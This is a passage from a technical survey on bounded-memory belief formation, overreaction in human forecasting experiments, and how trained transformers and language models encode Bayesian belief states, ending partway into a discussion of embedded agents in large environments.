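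Wilson shows that an agent already using the best rule has no reason to change any single step of it, given its beliefs in each memory state. The published version, *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (Wilson, 2014), describes the rule as an equilibrium of a game in which a different player controls each memory state. This explains why the rule could persist, but not how the players would learn the probability of each hypothesis in their memory state, which they need to know.

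For larger problems, Leung gives a simple rule that works well but isn't optimal. The agent's memory has a central state and one branch for each hypothesis. A signal that supports the current branch's hypothesis moves the agent outwards, and a signal for another hypothesis moves it back with a small probability. To follow this rule, the agent needs to know how likely each signal is under each hypothesis, but not its prior beliefs or payoffs. Its loss shrinks exponentially as the branches get longer.

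Halpern and colleagues suggest another response: counting the difficulty of finding a rule as one of its drawbacks. An agent might then reasonably choose a worse rule that is easier to find. But the agent would also have to weigh the drawbacks of different rules, which could itself be difficult.

Compte (2023), in *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs*, takes the objection more seriously and assumes that an agent can't adapt its rule to each problem, only adjust a single rule to work well on average across many. The agent ignores weak signals, notes which way the others point, and moves along a short row of memory states like Wilson's. On most problems, ignoring weak signals helps because they would mostly add noise. But if the evidence for a theory is strong and rare, while the evidence against it is weak and frequent, the agent registers almost none of the evidence against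 it.

One of Compte's examples is the belief that more babies are born at full moon. Suppose a maternity ward is crowded on 10% of nights, and the theory predicts that it is crowded on 30% of full-moon nights. A crowded full-moon night then favours the theory by 3 to 1, while a quiet one counts against it by only about 1.3 to 1. If the theory is false, 100 full moons will typically include 10 crowded nights and 90 quiet ones, which a Bayesian would combine into odds of about 100,000 to 1 against the theory. An agent that ignores evidence weaker than 1.5 to 1 would count the 10 crowded nights as support and disregard the 90 quiet ones.

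An agent with a rule designed for this problem would know that it registers only confirmations, whether or not the theory is true, so it would conclude nothing from them. Compte's agent does draw a conclusion from them, so its belief is wrong by all three benchmarks: the full-memory Bayesian, the actual frequencies and the best agent with the same memory. Extra memory states can make the error worse because they let the agent's belief move further in the wrong direction.

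## The best imperfect memory for a changing world

The agents in the previous section were learning a fact that never changed, and the best of them held on to early impressions. If the hidden quantity can change, an early impression may be out of date. If memory picks up noise every time it is updated, the agent can't preserve an early impression, even one that is still correct. In both cases the best agent gives more weight to recent evidence.

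### When the latest signal is enough

Monte and Said (2013), in *The Value of (Bounded) Memory in a Changing World*, take Hellman and Cover's problem but let the fact switch with probability $r$ at each step, like the regime in the alarm model. Each signal is still correct with probability $\rho$, and the agent wants its actions to match the current fact as often as possible. They prove that two memory states do as well as a full-memory Bayesian if

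$r \ge \rho(1-\rho)$.

If the Bayesian believes in H with probability exactly $\rho$, a low signal brings the belief back to even odds. So if the belief never rises above $\rho$, one contrary signal always brings it to even odds or below, and the latest signal alone determines the best action. The condition keeps the belief from rising above $\rho$ because, at that level, a possible switch removes at least as much confidence as another high signal adds. It holds in the alarm model, where $r$ is 0.2 and $\rho(1-\rho)$ is 0.09, but narrowly fails with the less reliable alarm, where $\rho(1-\rho)$ is 0.24. If signals are 99% accurate, the latest one is enough even when the fact switches only once in 100 steps.

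When the condition fails, an agent with two memory states does worse than the Bayesian, but it should still follow the latest signal. (Monte and Said consider only rules that treat H and L symmetrically and never move against a signal.) Suppose the agent acts on a contrary signal with probability $x$ and otherwise ignores it. Its memory state then matches the fact, as of the latest signal, in a share

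$\dfrac{r+(\rho-r)x}{2r+(1-2r)x}$

of all steps. If the fact is fixed, so that $r=0$, this equals $\rho$ for every positive $x$, and ignoring contrary signals does no harm in the long run. If the fact can switch, the share rises with $x$. In the alarm model it is 90% for an agent that always follows the signal, 79% for one that acts on half of the contrary signals, and 59% for one that acts on a tenth.

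Wilson's random inertia becomes useful again with three memory states, but only if the fact is stable enough. The best agent then leaves an extreme after a contrary signal with probability

$x = \sqrt{\dfrac{2r}{(1-2r)\,\rho(1-\rho)}}$,

provided that this is below 1. For $\rho = 0.6$ and one switch in 1,000 steps, the agent acts on about 9% of contrary signals. This is the same square-root rule as in Wilson's model, with a switch of the fact in place of the end of the process.

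If the fact switches more than about 9.7% of the time, the agent should act on every signal and move one place at a time. Above about 16.2%, it should skip the middle state and jump from one extreme to the other, so the third memory state is useless. A full-memory Bayesian would still do better than this agent until the rate reaches 24%. Between 16.2% and 18.5%, Monte and Said's formulas show that four memory states are better than two even though three are not. An agent that considered adding one state at a time would wrongly conclude that more memory had no value.

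### A noisy record instead of a few labels

In a changing world, even a Bayesian with full memory gives more weight to recent signals, so doing so isn't a bias. *Optimally Imprecise Memory and Biased Forecasts* (Azeredo da Silveira, Sung and Woodford, 2020) shows that an agent with noisy memory also gives more weight to recent signals when the hidden quantity is fixed, which is a bias relative to the full-memory Bayesian.

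The forecaster has to estimate the long-run mean $\mu$ of a series of numbers. It sees the present value exactly, but it knows about earlier values only through a noisy record of its cognitive state at the previous step, which consisted of that step's value and the record it had then. The model limits memory by penalizing the mutual information between the record and the previous cognitive state, which measures how much the record reduces uncertainty about that state. The penalty rises with the amount of information, and the forecaster chooses the record that best balances forecast accuracy against the penalty.

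In the simplest version, each value is $\mu$ plus independent noise. The only thing worth recording is the current estimate $\hat\mu$, and the best record has the form

$m = \lambda\hat\mu + \text{noise}$,

where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. The record carries $-\frac{1}{2}\log_2(1-\lambda)$ bits, so one bit per step gives $\lambda = 0.75$. Multiplying by $\lambda$ isn't a further loss. It pulls the record towards the prior mean of zero, which is the right correction for a noisy measurement.

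Let the prior variance of $\mu$ and the variance of the noise in each value both be 1. After the first value $y_1$, the best estimate is $y_1/2$, with an error variance of 0.5. The forecaster records 0.375 times $y_1$ plus noise. When it comes back to this record, its uncertainty about $\mu$ has risen to

$0.25\times1 + 0.75\times0.5 = 0.625$.

The second value therefore gets a weight of $0.625/1.625 = 5/13$ and the record gets 8/13. Averaged over the memory noise, the new estimate is

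$\frac{3}{13}\,y_1 + \frac{5}{13}\,y_2$,

whereas a full-memory Bayesian gives each value a weight of 1/3. If the values are 3 and then 0, the forecaster's estimate is 0.69 on average. If they are 0 and then 3, it is 1.15. The Bayesian's estimate is 1 in either order.

### Why the estimate never settles

A full-memory Bayesian eventually learns $\mu$ and stops responding to new values. The noisy forecaster keeps responding, because its uncertainty falls with each new value and rises again each time it relies on the record. In this example the two effects balance when the variance before each new value is $2^{-B}$, where $B$ is the number of bits per step. The newest value then always gets a weight of $1/(2^B+1)$, and each older value gets $1-2^{-B}$ times the weight of the one after it.

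| Bits per step | Weight on the newest value | Weight of each value relative to the next | Error variance | Values in an exact memory with the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.750 | 0.200 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.875 | 0.111 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.969 | 0.030 | 32 |

With one bit, the weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. The forecaster is as accurate as one with a window of two values, but it spreads its weight over the whole past.

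These weights add up to 2/3, so on average the estimate is two thirds as far from the prior mean as the truth is. The forecaster reacts too strongly to the latest value and too weakly to the evidence as a whole. It is still calibrated, like the agent that merges beliefs and reports their average. Two forecasters with separate memory noise will disagree after seeing identical data. With one bit each, the correlation between the fluctuations in their estimates is 2/3.

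Wilson's agent gives early signals too much influence at first, while this forecaster favours recent values from the second value onwards. One reason is that Wilson's agent stores a label, which can survive thousands of steps unchanged, whereas the forecaster rewrites a number with fresh noise at every step. Wilson's agent also makes only a single guess, while the forecaster has to be accurate at every step. Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues consider only linear records with Gaussian noise, which excludes a rule that ignores most contrary evidence. Recency weighting is optimal within that class, but they don't show that it is optimal among all records with the same information.

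The forecaster behaves much like a full-memory Bayesian who thinks the mean drifts. A Bayesian who believes the mean keeps about 87% of its distance from zero at each step has uncertainty that follows the same path as the one-bit forecaster's, and also gives the newest value a weight of 1/3. It gives the next two values weights of 0.19 and 0.11, while the forecaster gives them 0.17 and 0.08. It would be hard to tell from one person's weights alone whether they had a poor memory or believed the world was changing.

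### When remembering costs more than it saves

Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues also let the forecaster choose how much information to store, with a constant penalty per unit. They measure information in nats (a bit is 0.69 nats) and errors in units of the noise variance. If the prior variance is ten times the noise variance, the forecaster stores nothing once the penalty exceeds about 0.28 per nat.

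The change is abrupt. Their equations imply that just below this threshold the forecaster stores about 2.7 bits per step in the long run and has an error variance of about 0.38. Just above it, the forecaster stores nothing and the error variance is 0.91. Without memory, the forecaster treats every value as the first and moves its estimate 91% of the way from the prior mean to that value.

A small record isn't worth storing here because the prior is so wide. Half a bit still leaves a variance of about 5.4 before the next value arrives, so that value, with a noise variance of 1, determines the estimate almost alone. The record reduces the error by less than 0.07 but adds a memory penalty of almost 0.10. For the full 2.7 bits, the penalty is about equal to the reduction in error, and at a slightly higher penalty per bit they aren't worth storing either. If the prior variance is no larger than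 the noise variance, the optimal amount of memory instead shrinks smoothly to zero as the penalty per bit rises.

### Overreaction in a forecasting experiment

Many series are persistent, meaning that a high value tends to be followed by another high one. In the standard model, called a first-order autoregressive or AR(1) process, a share $\phi$ of the latest value's distance from the mean carries over to the next step, and new noise is added. The best forecast $h$ steps ahead is then

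$(1-\phi^h)\,\hat\mu + \phi^h y$,

where $y$ is the latest value. Both the estimated mean and the latest value now matter, but the best record is still a single noisy number. It combines the estimated mean with a negative multiple of the latest value, for example $\hat\mu - 0.3y$. The next value will contain part of the present one, and the forecaster has to subtract that part before it can learn anything about the mean.

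Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in *Overreaction in Expectations*, asked people to forecast such series. In the main experiment, 207 online participants each saw 40 values of a mean-zero series with one of six levels of persistence. They then forecast the next two values, saw one more value, and repeated this for 40 rounds. They were paid for accuracy. The researchers measured how much the one-step forecast rose when the latest value was one unit higher. For a forecaster who knows the process, this rise equals the true persistence. The last column divides the excess over the true persistence by $1-\phi$.

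| True persistence | Persistence implied by forecasts | Excess | Implied response of the estimated mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.99 | −0.01 | – |

Overreaction is largest for the series with no persistence, where the latest value should have no effect on the forecast. The noisy-memory model explains this by the weight that the best forecast puts on the estimated mean. If a unit rise in the latest value raises the estimated mean by $\beta$, the forecast rises by $\phi^h + (1-\phi^h)\beta$, so the excess is $(1-\phi^h)\beta$. The forecast is just the estimated mean when persistence is zero, but the weight on the mean falls to zero as persistence rises to 1, so errors in the mean affect the forecast less. The implied values of $\beta$ in the last column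 support this account, since they vary much less than the excess does.

Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues fitted their model to the one-step results and then used it to predict forecasts two, five and ten steps ahead. The same settings fit the overreaction at all these horizons. But many combinations of memory precision and prior uncertainty fit the one-step results equally well, so the experiment doesn't reveal how much people remember. For example, to produce the response of 0.45 to a series without persistence, the model needs a memory of about 0.3 bits per step if the prior variance equals the noise variance, but about 2.4 bits if the prior variance is ten times as large. Inferring a person's memory limit from their forecasts would require knowing how uncertain they were before they saw any data.

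### Rival explanations

Afrouzi and colleagues rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that 40 values are too few to learn from. A statistical program that estimated the process from the same data made forecasts close to the correct ones. Telling people the type of process didn't help either. In a test with 204 MIT students, those told that the series was AR(1), but not its mean or persistence, overreacted as much as those who weren't told.

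Several older models of expectations fit poorly. Adaptive and extrapolative rules give the latest value a fixed weight, so they predict about the same implied persistence for every series and too much overreaction when there is no persistence. Diagnostic expectations, in which people exaggerate any news that changes the correct forecast, wrongly predict no overreaction in a series without persistence, because the latest value doesn't change the correct forecast. A model in which people run regressions that gradually discount old data fits somewhat better but still predicts too little overreaction.

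Another proposal is that people use models that are too simple. In the "natural expectations" model of Fuster, Laibson and Mendel, people consider only the last few values of a series, so they miss slow reversals. Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues object that this should cause overreaction only when the series is complicated, whereas people overreact most to pure noise.

People might also overestimate persistence. In Gabaix's version, they pull every estimate of it towards a default level. Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction and Working Memory*, note that this predicts underreaction to the most persistent series, which they don't find. Long horizons provide a sharper test. Suppose the true persistence is 0.6 and the one-step response is 0.85, as in the table. If people only misjudge persistence, taking it to be 0.85, their response ten steps ahead should be $0.85^{10}$,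 or about 0.20. If the latest value has instead distorted their estimate of the mean, the response should be about 0.63, because the mean matters at every horizon. Afrouzi and colleagues find that overreaction doesn't fade at long horizons, which favours a distorted estimate of the mean.

Their own model also attributes overreaction to the forecaster's estimate of the mean, but the difficulty lies in retrieving past values, all of which remain available. The forecaster takes the latest value as a first guess at the mean and then decides how much past information to consult, which takes effort. Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues point out that in this model every value before the latest one should have the same influence, whereas with a noisy record older values should have less influence. Comparing how forecasts respond to values from two, five and ten rounds earlier would distinguish the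 two models.

| Explanation | Overreaction without persistence? | At long horizons | Influence of older values | Same forecast from the same data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy record | Yes | Remains | Falls with age | No |
| Costly retrieval | Yes | Remains | Equal | No |
| Belief in a drifting mean | Yes | Fades as fast as the expected drift reverses | Falls with age | Yes |
| Overestimated persistence | Yes | Fades | None | Yes |
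| Models with few past values | No | Can be large for complicated series | Only the last few count | Yes |
| Diagnostic expectations | No | Fades | Only the one before the latest counts | Yes |

The last column is the weakest test, because people who used any of these rules could also make careless errors and so disagree.

Two further treatments by Afrouzi and colleagues drew attention away from the latest value. One added a red line at zero, the true mean, and the other required participants to click on the value from ten rounds earlier before each forecast. Both reduced overreaction. The second treatment also raises a doubt about the role of memory, since a participant who can click on an old value doesn't have to remember it. An experiment that hid the history from some participants and showed it to others could measure how much of the overreaction comes from memory and how much from the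 effort of using visible information.

### People who know the mean

In *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction*, Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo (2025) report results that are harder to explain by people learning the mean. Their 124 participants, students at the University of Osaka, saw the last 40 values and the exact formula of the process on screen, including its persistence and enough information to work out its mean of 75. In each round they forecast the current value, which they hadn't yet seen, and the next one.

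For the series without persistence, the correct forecast was always 75. Yet participants who had no further information raised their forecast of the next value by an average of 0.64 for every 1 they added to their forecast of the current value. When the persistence was 0.6, they raised it by 0.76. Duffy and colleagues conclude that people overestimate persistence but have the right long-run mean in mind, since the two forecasts implied a mean between 74 and 75.

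The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weak. The implied mean comes from a straight line fitted to the forecasts, which gives a mean near 75 whenever both forecasts average about 75. Someone whose estimate of the mean moved above and below 75 with recent values would give similar forecasts for both rounds, and would also seem to overestimate persistence. Forecasts ten steps ahead could distinguish the two explanations, but the experiment didn't include any.

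Either way, the noisy-memory model predicts no overreaction here if people use the formula, since they have nothing left to learn about the mean. Some participants may have ignored the formula or failed to see what it implied. Others, as Duffy and colleagues suggest, may have started from the latest value and adjusted too little. Noisy memory of the mean therefore probably doesn't fully explain overreaction in such experiments, though it fits the earlier data well.

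In another treatment, each participant also received a private hint about the current value, equal to the true value plus an independent error. Individual forecasts again overreacted, but the median forecast underreacted. Suppose a series without persistence has a mean of 75 and a current value of 81. The errors in the hints are as variable as the series, so each person should move halfway from 75 towards their own hint. If everyone moves 60% of the way, each overreacts to their hint. But the hints average about 81, so the median forecast is about 78.6, still below the true value. The average forecast in a survey can therefore respond too slowly to news even when almost every forecaster overreacts.

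## What trained neural networks do with beliefs

Researchers who study people's forecasts have to infer the beliefs behind them. With a neural network, they can also record its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. They can train a network to predict the next symbol of a known hidden Markov model, giving it only the symbols and not the hidden states. They can then calculate the exact belief after every sequence of symbols and compare it with the activations.

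Such a comparison can show that networks encode approximate beliefs. It takes further evidence to show that the errors in these beliefs have a direction or change decisions. Most experiments so far test only whether networks encode the beliefs.

Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind current language models. For each symbol it reads, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to those numbers. The attention part of a layer brings in information from earlier positions. Unlike a finite-state controller, a transformer doesn't have to compress the past into $B$ bits, because it can access every earlier symbol in its context window. It still has to approximate the belief, because it has a fixed number of layers and attention can combine past symbols only in certain ways.

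### A fractal in the activations

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer on a process called Mess3. It belongs to the three-state family from the second section, where $x$ sets how often the hidden state changes and $\alpha$ how reliably the symbol reveals it. The exact beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. The final layer gives 64 numbers $a$ for each position, and the researchers used linear regression to find the map

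$b \approx Wa + c$

that came closest to the exact beliefs $b$. Applied to the activations, this map reproduced the fractal.

Two checks by Shai and colleagues suggest that the fractal didn't appear just because a regression with 64 inputs can fit many shapes. A map fitted to 20% of the data still worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each sequence had the wrong one, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also sharpened gradually during training, so it didn't come from the network's design or its random starting values.

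A more serious objection is that any good predictor must encode these probabilities. In Mess3, different beliefs always give different forecasts of the next symbol, so a network that forecasts accurately must contain the information somewhere. The result still shows that a linear map can extract this information, but it doesn't show that the network represents anything beyond its next forecast.

Shai and colleagues therefore also tested a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. An observer gives even odds to each random bit, but must know whether the first or second comes next to predict the symbols after it. An observer of this process can hold 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same next-symbol forecast. Distances between beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between their representations in the network,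 while distances between next-symbol forecasts explained only 31%. The full set of beliefs appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers. The final layer can drop any distinction that doesn't affect the next symbol.

### How attention approximates the filter

Exact updating handles one symbol at a time, and the effect of each symbol depends on the belief before it. Attention handles all positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a single layer of attention can do if it only adds up separate contributions from past symbols. Let $\pi$ be the long-run distribution of hidden states and $T$ the table of transition probabilities when the symbols are ignored. The exact belief after $t$ symbols is

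$b_t = \dfrac{\pi\,T^{(x_1)}\cdots T^{(x_t)}}{\pi\,T^{(x_1)}\cdots T^{(x_t)}\mathbf{1}}$,

while the constrained version is

$r_t = \pi + \displaystyle\sum_{n=0}^{t-1}\left(\dfrac{\pi\,T^{(x_{t-n})}}{\pi\,T^{(x_{t-n})}\mathbf{1}}\,T^{\,n} - \pi\right)$.

The fraction in the sum is the belief based on one symbol alone, and $T^n$ carries it forward $n$ steps to the present. In the alarm model, each reading contributes 0.24 in favour of one regime, and this contribution is multiplied by 0.6 at every later step.

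| Readings, oldest first | Exact belief | Constrained sum |
|---|---|---|
| alarm, alarm | 0.777 | 0.884 |
| silence, alarm | 0.656 | 0.596 |
| alarm, silence | 0.344 | 0.404 |
| silence, silence, silence, alarm | 0.629 | 0.458 |

The sum gives older readings too much influence. If the latest reading is an alarm, changing the one before it from silence to an alarm raises the exact belief by 0.12 but the sum by 0.29. The sum accounts for the chance that the regime has switched since the older reading, but not for how much the newer reading has already reduced the uncertainty. In the last row, three old silences outweigh a new alarm and put the sum below 0.5, although the exact belief is above it. During a long run of alarms, the sum approaches 1.1, which is too large to be a probability.

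Piotrowski and colleagues found the constrained version inside one-layer transformers trained on Mess3. Just after attention, the activations formed a fractal that matched the constrained equation and differed visibly from the exact beliefs. The second part of the layer, a small network that acts on each position separately, then warped this fractal into a shape close to the exact one. The transformer therefore largely corrects the sum's systematic errors before it makes a forecast.

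The theory also predicts the attention weights. In Mess3, the influence of a symbol $n$ steps back should be proportional to $(1-3x)^n$, and the measured weights followed this closely. If $x$ is above 1/3, this number is negative for odd $n$, but attention weights can't be negative. A transformer with a single set of attention weights should therefore fail, and it did. A transformer with two sets recovered the correct beliefs. The match between the predicted and observed fractals was best for $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.6 and gradually worsened outside that range.

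In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a similar network, a one-layer transformer, on a single three-state process. It made almost the same forecasts as the best linear predictor based on the last eight symbols. This description is compatible with Piotrowski and colleagues' account, since a sum of fading contributions is nearly the same as a sum over a recent window.

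### Longer training and longer sequences

More training makes the encoded beliefs more accurate, but perhaps only up to a point. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps each, ten times as long as Shai and colleagues had. The error of the recovered beliefs fell steadily, roughly as a power of the number of steps. But in a single run of 100 million steps, the error later rose and then began to level off.

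Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network converges to a representation that it can compute exactly and that is close to the Bayesian one. The network could pass near the exact beliefs on the way, which would explain the dip. A simple model of this process predicted the levelling off before it appeared, but the model doesn't fit the numbers well. If the explanation is right, part of the error is permanent. The experiment doesn't show whether that part makes the beliefs too confident or too cautious.

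Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, tested whether a transformer stays accurate on sequences longer than those it was trained on. Each sequence began with a description of a new five-state hidden Markov model, so the network couldn't memorise the answers. They trained it on sequences of 20 observations and measured how far its uncertainty, in bits, was from the exact value. They also tested a version with no attention in the top two layers.

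| Observations | Average error, full network | Average error, no late attention |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (as in training) | 0.000075 | 0.0016 |
| 30 | 0.0125 | 0.555 |
| 50 | 0.0288 | 1.79 |

Agarwal and colleagues take the smooth growth of the error as strong evidence that the full network has learned a rule that works at any position. The averages suggest a more limited success. If the network predicts the first 20 observations as accurately in long sequences as in short ones, its average error must be about 0.037 bits over the next 10 observations and 0.053 bits over the 20 after that. The error therefore rises several-hundredfold soon after the training length, then grows slowly. In a process that forgets, a rule that made the same small error at every step would be about as accurate at step 50 as at step 20. The full network's errors are still small in absolute terms, whereas the version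 without late attention becomes useless.

They also compared network designs of similar size. Recurrent networks carry a state of fixed size from one symbol to the next, so they are closer than transformers to the finite-memory agents of earlier sections. Mamba, a recent recurrent design, had an average error of 0.024 bits, compared with 0.049 for the transformer. The LSTM, an older recurrent design, had an error of 0.41 bits, no better than a network with no mechanism for handling sequences. So a network with a fixed-size state can filter accurately, but much depends on how it updates that state.

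### Several hidden variables at once

Storing separate beliefs about parts of a system saves a lot of memory but loses any correlations between the parts. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether transformers do this on their own in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They ran five hidden processes side by side and combined their outputs into one of 432 symbols. Separate beliefs need two dimensions per process, or ten in total, while a joint belief needs $3^5-1=242$.

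When the processes were independent, the activations settled into about 11 dimensions, which explained 95% of their variation, and beliefs about different processes lay in nearly perpendicular directions. Storing a separate belief about each process loses no information in this case. The result was the same in networks with room for the full joint belief.

The researchers then replaced some symbols at random, which makes the exact beliefs about the parts depend on each other. Suppose two parts are each equally likely to be high or low, and a report on both is correct half the time and random otherwise. After a report of "high, high", each part is high with probability 0.75. If the agent then learns that the first part is low, the report must have been random, so the probability that the second is high should fall to 0.5, but an agent with a separate belief about each part would leave it at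 0.75.

At every noise level, the networks first settled on about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise they later added dimensions and made better forecasts. So the networks start with separate beliefs even when these lose information, and training removes the distortion only if it affects forecasts enough. The experiment measured the number of dimensions but not whether the forecasts were overconfident before the networks added more.

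In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) extended this to interacting agents, each of which receives the other's output as its input. The transformer is an outside observer that predicts their behaviour. The researchers proved that an observer who sees every message, and whose initial beliefs about the agents are independent, can keep separate beliefs about each agent without losing information, because the messages carry all the influence the agents have on each other. For one such pair, a linear map recovered the beliefs about both agents, explaining at least 99.2% of the variation.

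They also replaced the part of the activations that encoded the belief about one agent with the corresponding part from a different history. The network's forecasts moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied. This intervention, called patching, shows that the network uses the information, whereas a linear map alone can show only that the information is present. Patching didn't work for every process they tried.

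In a larger version, up to five agents passed messages around a circle. Storing separate beliefs about $N$ agents takes $8N$ dimensions, while storing a joint belief takes $9^N-1$. For five agents, that is 40 dimensions versus 59,048. The networks used about as many dimensions as separate beliefs require. But hiding one agent's messages can make the belief harder to store, because the observer can no longer separate the agents' influences. In one example with two agents, hiding the messages raised the dimension of the exact belief from 8 to about 22, and the average dimension of the networks' activations rose from 16 to 27.

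### Language models

Large language models haven't trained on these processes, so they have to work out the rules from the text they are given. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. The forecasts improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear maps from the best layer explained between 83% and 99% of the variation in the exact beliefs.

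The forecasts were less impressive. Those of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, were typically about as accurate as those of the best predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. The activations contained enough information to do better, so some of it did not reach the output. The high figures for the encoded beliefs also overstate somewhat what the models learned, because even when the models read letters drawn independently at random, a linear map could recover much of the belief that recent letters would imply. For most processes, the fit was better on real sequences than on random ones, and only this difference shows that a model has picked up the structure of the process.

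Patching is evidence that the models use these beliefs. When Balcells and colleagues inserted a different belief at the last ten positions, the forecasts moved towards what that belief implied, but inserting a random belief had no such effect. However, the network may have used only the part of the belief that determines the next-letter forecast. The experiments don't show whether the rest of the belief influences later forecasts.

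Dai and colleagues tested 12 language models on 75 processes and found that no single prediction method matched the models' forecasts on every process. They also found information in earlier layers that later layers bypassed, so researchers can sometimes decode a belief that the network does not use.

Evidence from ordinary language is weaker. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write text while a hidden variable with eight states influenced its choice of words. The states formed a ring, and the variable occasionally moved to a neighbouring one. A smaller network trained on this text encoded enough for a linear map to identify the current state 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer. But a network trained on text in which the variable could jump to any state reached 52% on the same test. Most of the accuracy therefore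 came from recognising the state's effect on recent words, and relatively little from learning how the state moves.

In natural text, nobody knows the hidden states in advance. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched a language model for groups of features that might encode a belief over three or more states. In five of the 13 candidate groups, the mixture of features predicted the next word better than any single feature did. An experiment that altered the activations supported only one of these five, and random groups of features often scored about as well in that experiment. Levinson treats the evidence as preliminary.

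### Whether the errors have a direction

Most of these studies report squared or absolute errors, which are the same size whether a belief is too high or too low. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Same Answer, Different Future*. They gave nine language models (8 to 397 billion parameters) information about a coin, then showed them new tosses and measured how many it took to balance the earlier information. A Bayesian should count a record of 64 tosses as 64 tosses.

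The models treated such a record as if it contained only 20 to 53 tosses, so all nine gave new evidence too much weight. Suppose half of the 64 tosses were heads, and 12 of the next 16 are heads. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would expect heads with probability 0.55. If the old record counted as only 20 tosses, the probability would be 0.61. The error resembles that of the noisy forecaster in the previous section, but the cause must be different, because the whole record was still in the model's context.

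The direction of the bias depended on the form of the evidence. When the models read a summary of the counts instead, the same 64 tosses counted as anything from 9 to 151. Larger models were no closer to the correct value. The bias nearly disappeared when the models first reasoned in writing and recorded the counts. The 64 tosses then counted as 58 to 67 in either form, so the bias isn't a fixed property of these models.

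The choice of benchmark matters here too. The group Simplex, where several of these researchers work, describes networks trained on sequences of tosses of 29 coins with different biases. When such a network sees tosses of a fair coin, its forecasts get worse at first. After one head, it should expect another with probability 0.66, because coins that favour heads have become more likely. Someone who knew that the coin was fair would call this overreaction, but a full-memory Bayesian with the same training would make the same forecast.

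### Whether the errors change decisions

Patching shows that an encoded belief can affect a forecast. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) studies recommendations, which are closer to decisions than forecasts are. The researchers inserted a chosen belief into the activations and checked whether the recommendation changed when, and only when, a Bayesian assistant with that belief would change it. The recommendations followed the inserted belief, but only after large changes to the activations. The experiment therefore does not show whether the much smaller errors that arise on their own would change any recommendation.

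An inserted belief may also be less stable than one based on evidence, a difference that an experiment would not detect if it checked only the next answer. Li and colleagues altered activations so that a model gave the same answer as it would after a long record of tosses. In two models with 8 billion parameters, 16 new tosses undid the change, while a neutral passage of similar length did not.

None of these experiments compares a network's decisions with those it would make if its belief were exact. Researchers could test this in the alarm model by training a network to decide whether to shut the machine down, with a threshold that varies from case to case, and decoding its belief before each choice. If an error in the belief caused a wrong choice, replacing that belief with the exact one should correct the choice. The test would need thresholds close to the beliefs that occur, because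 a small error wouldn't change the choice when the belief is far from the threshold.

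## When the agent is part of an environment it cannot model

The agent in the alarm model has too little memory, but its model is correct. An agent can also have the opposite problem, with plenty of room for its beliefs but no true hypothesis to hold them about. Its model is then misspecified, and storing the belief more precisely doesn't help. (Leung's agent in a big world was different again. The truth was among its hypotheses, but it had too few memory states to tell them all apart.)

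### Why the true environment may be missing

A Bayesian agent starts with a set of possible environments and shifts probability towards those that fit its observations. Realizability means that the true environment has positive probability from the start. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent inside its environment can't ensure this by modelling everything in detail. An exact model of the environment would include an exact model of the agent. That part alone would have to be as big as the agent, which would leave no room for anything else.

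A second obstacle would remain even if memory were unlimited. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone drawing a map of a road that is still under construction. No accurate map exists, because the map is part of what it describes, and the builders will see it and then choose a route that makes it wrong.

A large world can follow a short law, which weakens the argument from size. Demski and Garrabrant accept that a small agent might know the true physics and starting conditions but be able to work out their consequences only roughly. But Bayes' rule requires a probability for each observation under each hypothesis, and the agent can't get one from a law whose consequences it can't compute. In practice, such an agent has to use simpler hypotheses, all of which may be false.

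### An agent inside a larger computation

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big world hypothesis is that the world is much bigger than any agent in it, so an agent may do best by adapting continually instead of looking for one fixed solution. Researchers usually study this by limiting an agent's memory or computation by hand. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead derives the limit from the fact that the agent is part of its environment.

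In this setup, the environment is a computation that can run any program and follows the same local rule everywhere. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that are either on or off, where a cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. The agent is a finite patch of the grid. Some of its cells hold its internal state, and others serve as inputs and outputs.

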